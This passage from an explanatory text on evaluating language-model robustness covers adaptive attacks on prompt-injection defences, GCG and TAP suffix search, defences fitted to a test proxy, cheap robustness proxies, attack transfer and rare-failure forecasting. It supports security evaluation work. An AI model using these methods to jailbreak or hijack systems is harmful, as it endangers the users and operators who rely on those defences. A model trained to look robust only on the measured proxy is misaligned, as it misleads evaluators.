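If the added step changes the image only slightly, the attacker can get around the first cause by running the step normally when computing the classifier's output but ignoring it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow over many iterations. To deal with randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For very long computations, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of variables whose gradients behave normally.

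Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which their designers claimed would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Accuracy on attacked images fell to 0% for four of the seven and below 10% for two more.

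The better of the other two defences trained the classifier on attacks generated during training. The classifier still labelled 47% of attacked images correctly, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that invalidated the original claims for the defence. So a failed attack sometimes reflects real, if partial, robustness.

They also list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

- One-step attacks beat attacks that take many steps.
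- Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them.
- Random sampling finds successes where gradients find none.
- Allowing larger changes to the image doesn't raise the success rate.
- Allowing unlimited changes doesn't raise it to 100%.

Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), because the five signs don't cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had said themselves that the list might be incomplete.

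With language models, the warning signs can also appear when no defence has obfuscated the gradients. On Qwen3-4B, which had no added defence, random proposals did at least as well as gradients, and TAP, which uses no gradients, did much better than GCG. Both results are on the list of warning signs, but here they reflect the difficulty of searching over tokens. A reviewer should therefore look for a change between the undefended control and the defended model, such as gradients that help on the first but not on the second.

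The sign about larger changes carries over better, because more adversarial tokens should make an attack stronger. Pandya and colleagues found that ordinary GCG succeeded against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B in 12.5% of examples with 20 tokens and 45% with 35. The extra tokens went before the injected instruction, so their position may have helped as well as their number. Either way, the defence looked stronger than it was partly because the standard test used a 20-token suffix.

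### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

Seven years after the study of image defences, three of those researchers' concerns arose again with language models: defences were being tested with fixed attacks, borrowed search methods and small budgets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The paper's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The defences included special prompts, extra training, filters that look for injections, and methods that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know.

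The researchers chose an attack for each defence. One method used reinforcement learning to train a language model on the scores its proposed attacks received. In another, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. The researchers used GCG only against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised prompt. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

The results don't point to a single fault in the earlier evaluations. GCG with its ordinary loss succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, so that loss was good enough there. Against StruQ, an older relative of SecAlign, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case using only the probability of the target text as its score, so a better search was again enough. For the tool-calling tasks in AgentDojo, though, Nasr and colleagues judged log-probability unhelpful as a score and instead gave the attacker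 the agent's written output and a rating from 1 to 10. Both the objective and the search differ from GCG's, so those results can't show which of the two was at fault.

Their AgentDojo results include undefended controls. These are some of them, with a single handwritten template as the fixed attack:

| Model | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
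| Llama-3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign training | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | MELON, which compares two runs | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who tested MELON only on that model could correctly report a 0% success rate, but the defence would not have caused it. On Llama-3.3, the training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the adaptive search succeeded on 96% of cases, so the drop was not solid evidence that the training worked.

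PIGuard had the largest effect on the adaptive search in this table. It also reduced the share of ordinary user tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, and an agent that completes fewer tasks of any kind is harder to hijack.

The fixed and adaptive columns aren't directly comparable. The search succeeds on a case if any of up to 800 queries works, so part of the gap between the columns comes from the number of attempts. Comparing the search with and without the defence avoids this problem. The median query counts include only cases in which the search succeeded, so they understate the effort needed for the others.

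Even this search missed attacks that existed. The search and the human participants both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them and at least one person succeeded in every one, so it would have been wrong to treat any of the search's failures on these combinations as proof of resistance. The people did have an advantage, because many of them tried each combination independently while the search had one run.

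### Defences fitted to the proxy

A defence can also raise the target loss without closing off other ways to comply. Suppose an attack on the origami model produces these openings, each of which leads to real instructions unless it is a refusal:

| Opening | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane" | 40% | 0.04% |
| "Here is how to fold a paper crane" | 20% | 35% |
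| Other compliant openings | 10% | 15% |
| Refusal | 30% | 49.96% |
| **Attack success** | **70%** | **50%** |
| **Target loss** | **0.92** | **7.82** |

The developer trained the model never to begin with "Sure". The target loss rose more than eightfold, but the attack still succeeds half the time. A new search that minimises this loss may succeed much less than 50% of the time, because it selects inputs that make "Sure" more likely and ignores whether they make "Here is" more likely. The developer would then report a high loss and a low success rate, which agree because both depend on the same target text.

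This can happen without developers intending it, because the standard opening is common enough in published attacks to end up in training data and internal tests.

A developer could instead train the model to begin with "Sure" and then refuse. The target loss would stay low while the success rate fell, as in the first row of the diagnostic table. In both cases, the remedy is to attack with an objective that the developer did not use in training. For example, on Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a response-based objective and a better starting response raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 50%.

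The reviewer can ask for the loss on several other openings, preferably ones that the undefended model writes when it complies. If training raised the loss on the standard opening by 7 and hardly changed the others, the defence is specific to the proxy. If the loss rose on all the openings, training probably affected compliance more generally, though a new search with a different target is still a better test.

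*SecAlign* does a check of this kind by replacing "Hacked" with "Hello World" and "Serendipity", and handwritten attacks still never succeed. The defence therefore probably hadn't just learned to avoid one word. However, a stronger search had an 80% success rate against it on 20 different target texts.

### When the attack exceeds the stated threat

A developer may accept that a stronger attack works but object that no real attacker could run it. That objection depends on the threat model, a statement of what attackers know, what they control and what resources they have. If a developer claims only that an agent resists strangers who can send it one email, an attack that uses the model's weights, the user's exact request and thousands of trial runs doesn't refute that claim.

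Athalye and colleagues avoided this objection by testing each image defence under the limits its own paper set. They note that attacks that break those limits often succeed easily, but such success would have proved nothing about the original claims.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of compute, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver, as in cryptography. But they don't count a defence as secure in this sense if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in 24 hours.

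That is a reasonable standard for a claim of robustness, but it doesn't settle the narrower claim that a defense makes attacks take more queries. A developer could fairly make that claim for MetaSecAlign, whose training raised the median number of queries needed for a first success from 14 to 37. A reviewer could then ask for the success rate at 10, 100 and 800 queries instead of one figure. Whether the extra queries deter attackers depends on what a successful attack is worth to them.

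The reply holds if the developer stated the limits before the attack, the deployed product enforces them, and the attack depends on exceeding them. A limit on queries, for example, protects little if attackers can practise on their own accounts and send only the finished attack to the victim. Keeping the weights secret also protects little if an attack developed on a similar public model works on the secret one.

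The checkpoint attack on SecAlign needs files that developers rarely publish, so most attackers couldn't run it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and present the attack as an audit for developers to run before release. They then replaced the checkpoints with 51 models made by blending the weights of the original and defended models in small steps. Using these, the attack succeeded on 90% of 20 examples (95% confidence interval 70% to 97%). Anyone who can download both sets of weights can do the same, so developers of open-weight models can no longer dismiss the attack because attackers lack the checkpoints.

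The attack also assumed that the attacker knew the user's request. Pandya and colleagues make the same assumption but say it is often unrealistic. Yang and colleagues therefore used checkpoints to optimise one suffix on ten requests and tried it on 198 others. Against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 75.3% of them, while suffixes from ordinary GCG never worked. They also tried a suffix developed on this model against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with a newer version of the defence. It succeeded 63.9% of the time, although the attack used none of that model's weights or checkpoints and wasn't tailored to individual requests. The developer's reply still has some merit where attackers have no similar model to practise on, because suffixes developed on defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked against Meta-SecAlign-8B.

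## Predicting success on other models from cheap measurements

A tester comparing thirty models, or thirty checkpoints of one model, can rarely run a full set of attacks on each. Whether a measurement that takes less compute can replace the attacks depends on what the tester wants to predict. The same measurement can be good at ranking models by robustness but bad at predicting whether a particular attack will work.

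Suppose three models receive the same 100 plain origami requests and answer 0, 3 and 12 of them. A full set of attacks later succeeds on 30, 60 and 95 of the requests. The counts of plain requests answered rank the models correctly by attack success. But the first model refused all 100, so its responses don't help predict which 30 requests the attacks will succeed on. Comparing a loss with attack success on a single model tests only whether the loss predicts which requests will succeed, not how the models will rank.

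### Six attacks and three cheap measures

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested the ranking of models. (This is a separate paper from the study of repeated sampling that Beyer also led.) They attacked 33 open-weight models with 300 harmful requests and six methods, which supplied 727 prompts for each request:

| Method | How it produces prompts | Prompts per request |
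|---|---|---|
| GCG | Replaces tokens, guided by gradients | 250 |
| AmpleGCG | Uses a model trained on successful GCG suffixes | 200 |
| Human jailbreaks | Inserts the request into handwritten templates | 112 |
| AutoDAN | Recombines and rewrites handwritten prompts | 100 |
| BEAST | Builds a suffix token by token | 40 |
| PAIR | Has a language model revise the prompt after each response | 25 |

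They tried the intermediate prompts of each search as well as the final one, so a working prompt still counted if the search later replaced it with one that had a lower loss. They generated one response to each prompt, using greedy decoding. A response counted as harmful only if both the HarmBench classifier and LlamaGuard 3 flagged it, and a request counted as broken if any of its 727 prompts succeeded. This took more than seven million attempts in total.

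For each model, they then measured three success rates that require little compute. Two of them use direct prompting, which sends the request unchanged, and prefilling, which adds an affirmative opening to the response.

The third measure is an attack on continuous embeddings. A model converts each input token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, before processing it. GCG can only choose among the embeddings of real tokens. An embedding attack changes the numbers directly, in small steps along the gradient, and may end at values that match no token. The search is much faster because gradients are reliable for small steps. The attack is useful as a measurement but isn't realistic, because nobody could type the result into a chat window and the tester needs the model's weights.

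On one high-end graphics processor, the six attacks took an average of 1,731 seconds per request. Direct prompting and prefilling took about 1 second and the embedding attack about 5. Testing 33 models on 300 requests would take roughly 4,800 hours with the six attacks and under 3 hours with direct prompting.

### A good ranking and a poor straight line

Across model families, direct prompting ranked the models best. Its Spearman rank correlation with the success of the combined attacks was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two measures. Beyer and colleagues also report a Kendall correlation of 0.83 for direct prompting, which means that, without ties, it put about 91% of pairs of models in the right order.

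Direct prompting was much worse at predicting the attack success rate itself. Among variants of Llama-3-8B, its linear correlation with attack success was 0.62, lower than for either of the other measures. The highest linear correlation in the paper's abstract is 0.87, probably for the embedding attack.

The two kinds of correlation differ because most direct success rates are close to zero. Here are five invented models:

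| Model | Direct prompting | Combined attacks | Prediction from the best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 20% | 55% |
| B | 1% | 45% | 55% |
| C | 2% | 70% | 56% |
| D | 4% | 90% | 57% |
| E | 60% | 100% | 102% |

The rank correlation is 1, but the linear correlation is 0.63. Models A to D are so close together on direct prompting that a straight line predicts nearly the same rate for all four, although their actual attack success rates range from 20% to 90%. Model E, far from the others, largely determines the slope. So a tester could use direct prompting to choose the most robust of several checkpoints, but not to claim that attacks on that checkpoint succeed less than 30% of the time.

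Small rates also take many requests to measure. A model that answers 2% of plain harmful requests has a 36% chance of refusing all 50 in a test, so several models that differ in robustness may all score zero. This fits Beyer and colleagues' finding that the embedding attack ranked the models better with fewer than 50 requests, while direct prompting ranked them better with 50 or more. They expect the number needed to grow as models become more robust.

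These measures may be most practical during training. Beyer and colleagues applied circuit-breaker training to Llama-3-8B for between 1 and 300 steps and measured the resulting models. All three low-compute measures followed the attack success rate fairly closely, and direct prompting again ranked the models most accurately. A developer could check every saved version this way and run the compute-heavy attacks on only the best few.

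### What could break the ranking

The 33 models were mostly below 10 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones. They also weren't independent, because about a third were copies of Llama-3-8B that Beyer and colleagues had fine-tuned, and several others were variants of the same few base models.

Counting a request as broken after one success in 727 also makes the result sensitive to judge errors. If the two judges together wrongly accepted one failed response in 1,000, and these errors were independent across responses, about half of the requests would count as broken without any real success. Requiring both judges to agree reduces this risk. But if they make more mistakes on some models than on others, those mistakes could raise both the direct and the attacked rate and inflate the correlation.

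A ranking based on greedy responses may also change under repeated sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plain harmful requests to five models and compared one greedy response with 10,000 samples per request. These are the shares of requests with at least one harmful response:

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
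|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Apart from the tie, the models are in the same order in both columns, which is mildly encouraging for direct prompting. But the greedy rates of the last four models come from about five, five, three and one harmful responses, so the order could easily have been different. Angell and colleagues also report that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B changed places after 1,000 samples. With this many samples, a judge that wrongly accepts one response in 10,000 would produce a false success on 63% of requests.

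The biggest risk is probably that developers will start training models to score well on the proxy. Someone could fine-tune a model to refuse the 300 test requests in their exact wording. Its direct success rate would fall to zero, but rewritten requests might work as well as before. *Fast Proxies* includes no such model. It does include models trained against embedding attacks, which are one of its three proxies, but its correlations pool these models with the rest. Analyzing them separately would show whether the embedding attack makes them look more robust than they are.

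### Attacks developed on one model and tried on another

People outside the company that owns a closed model cannot compute its gradients, and often cannot compute the probability of a target text either. Attackers and testers therefore minimise the target loss on an open model, called a surrogate, and send the finished prompt to the closed one. The surrogate's loss then has to predict success on a model they did not use in the search.

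Hofer and colleagues tried this with agents. They took injections that GCG had optimised on Qwen3-4B and used them unchanged on seven other models, with 20 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo. Some injections were for a single task and others for many tasks:

| Model | Single-task injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
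| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

These success rates cover only attacks that had already worked at least once on the surrogate. Hofer and colleagues excluded the rest, and including them would have lowered the rates. The injections also state the attacker's goal in plain words, which sometimes works without any optimised tokens. On Qwen3-4B, the plain instruction succeeded about 25% of the time in the Slack tasks and 20% in the banking tasks, but almost never in the other two environments. A tester would need to try the plain instruction on the larger Qwen models too, to find out how much the optimised tokens add there.

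Attacks transferred far better within the Qwen family than from it to other families. SecAlign suffixes from a similar Llama model also succeeded on Meta-SecAlign-8B, which fits the same pattern.

Success on the surrogate, Qwen3-4B, was a poor guide to which kind of injection would work better on other models. Injections optimised on a single task did better than those optimised on many tasks on the surrogate, but worse on all three larger Qwen models, although the difference on the Thinking version was negligible. This is probably because an injection optimised on many tasks can't depend as much on the details of one prompt. The comparison used 20 task pairs, so it is only suggestive.

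A failed transfer is also only weak evidence that the other model is robust. In the main experiments, GCG injections from open models succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-5, missing most of the weaknesses that TAP found by querying GPT-5 during its search. TAP succeeded 4.7% of the time, and for 30% of task pairs, at least one of four universal TAP runs worked.

Some properties of a suffix seem to predict transfer. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, for each of four small open models, then tried the suffixes on other requests and other models. Some suffixes failed on the request GCG had optimised them for but worked on others.

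Similarity in meaning between requests explained at most 5% of the variation in how well suffixes transferred between them within a model. A statistical model that also accounted for the specific request and suffix explained 61% to 79%. Success therefore depends much more on how easy the request is and how strong the suffix is than on how well the two match.

Ball and colleagues found better predictors inside the model. Researchers can estimate a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Suffixes transferred more often when the request without the suffix activated this direction weakly and when the suffix pushed the activity strongly away from it. Shifts in other directions mattered less, by an amount that varied between models. These measurements require only forward passes, but researchers must run them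 on the attacked model, which they can't do if its internals are closed to them.

They also found that suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B transferred better to Qwen-2.5-3B than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama. This may mean that suffixes that work on a model that is harder to attack are stronger. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to attack, so any suffixes would probably succeed more often on it.

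### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Estimating a failure's low probability can be useful even if the failure never occurs in a test. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate probabilities in small models that are too low to measure by random sampling. Later work applies the idea to deployed chat models, where a failure that doesn't occur in 1,000 requests may still occur in a million.

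In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with each request's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour and extrapolate from the highest ones. If the behaviour is writing one fixed sentence, the negative logarithm of that probability is the target loss. They assume that the lowest loss expected among n requests shrinks by a constant factor whenever n grows tenfold, and they fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation set. Suppose the lowest expected loss is 13.8 for 100 requests and 9.2 for 1,000, a fall of one third. The forecast is then 6.1 for 10,000 requests and 4.1 for 100,000, so the probability for the worst request rises from one in a million among 100 requests to almost 2% among 100,000.

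To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous topics. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared them with the highest probability they found among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They used two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in one setting that used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. But some forecasts were badly wrong, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by no more than one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.4 on average, a factor of 2,500. Larger evaluation sets reduced the average error from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 requests to 1.3 with 1,000. A simpler method, which fits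 a bell curve to all the scores instead of a trend to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high.

Most of these forecasts concern a fixed sentence, so they are as overconstrained as the target loss. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 responses per request and counting those that contained a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Part of this improvement is automatic, because 100 samples can't measure a probability as small as one in a million, which rules out errors of many orders of magnitude.

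Angell and colleagues criticise the fixed sentence and estimate the probability of any harmful response instead. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more often, sample from this altered model, and correct for the change:

estimated probability = average of [p(response) / q(response) × verdict],

where p is the original model's probability for the response, q is the altered model's, and the verdict is 1 for harmful and 0 otherwise. If half the samples are harmful and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs the model's weights, and the estimate is only as good as the judge.

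Using these estimates, the researchers found that ordinary rewording could change a request's probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, even though nobody had tried to make the new wording more effective. They then used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the rest, and reported that the forecasts were reliable. But there were 25 versions of each original request, divided at random, so nearly every request in the second group had another version of itself in the first. Forecasting would be harder for requests with no such match.

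SABER, which forecasts the success of repeated attacks, uses judged attempts and no output probabilities. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the success rate within N attempts from the rate within a smaller number n:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

The exponent α describes how many requests have a very low chance of success per attempt, and comes from fitting a beta distribution to the observed counts. If 80% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 90%.

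Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, SABER's forecasts from 100 attempts missed the measured success rate at 1,000 attempts by 1.66 percentage points on average and about 6 points at most. The ordinary formula, applied to each request's observed rate, missed by 12.04 points on average because it gives a request with no success in 100 attempts zero chance of ever being broken.

The same experiments show that ranking attacks by one attempt per request can give the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing a request's spelling and capitalization did worse than a trained suffix generator on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Within 1,000 attempts, the random changes reached a 93% success rate, compared with 75% for the generator.

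All these forecasts assume that future requests or attempts come from the same source as the tested ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long responses. Their method needs as few as 200 queries and no access to probabilities. They draw prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's token embeddings, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Attack searches are designed to leave any such distribution. Jones and colleagues' trend might predict the best of 100,000 requests that a language model writes independently, but a GCG run that scores 100,000 candidates uses each result to choose the next, so it can reach prompts that independent sampling would almost never produce.
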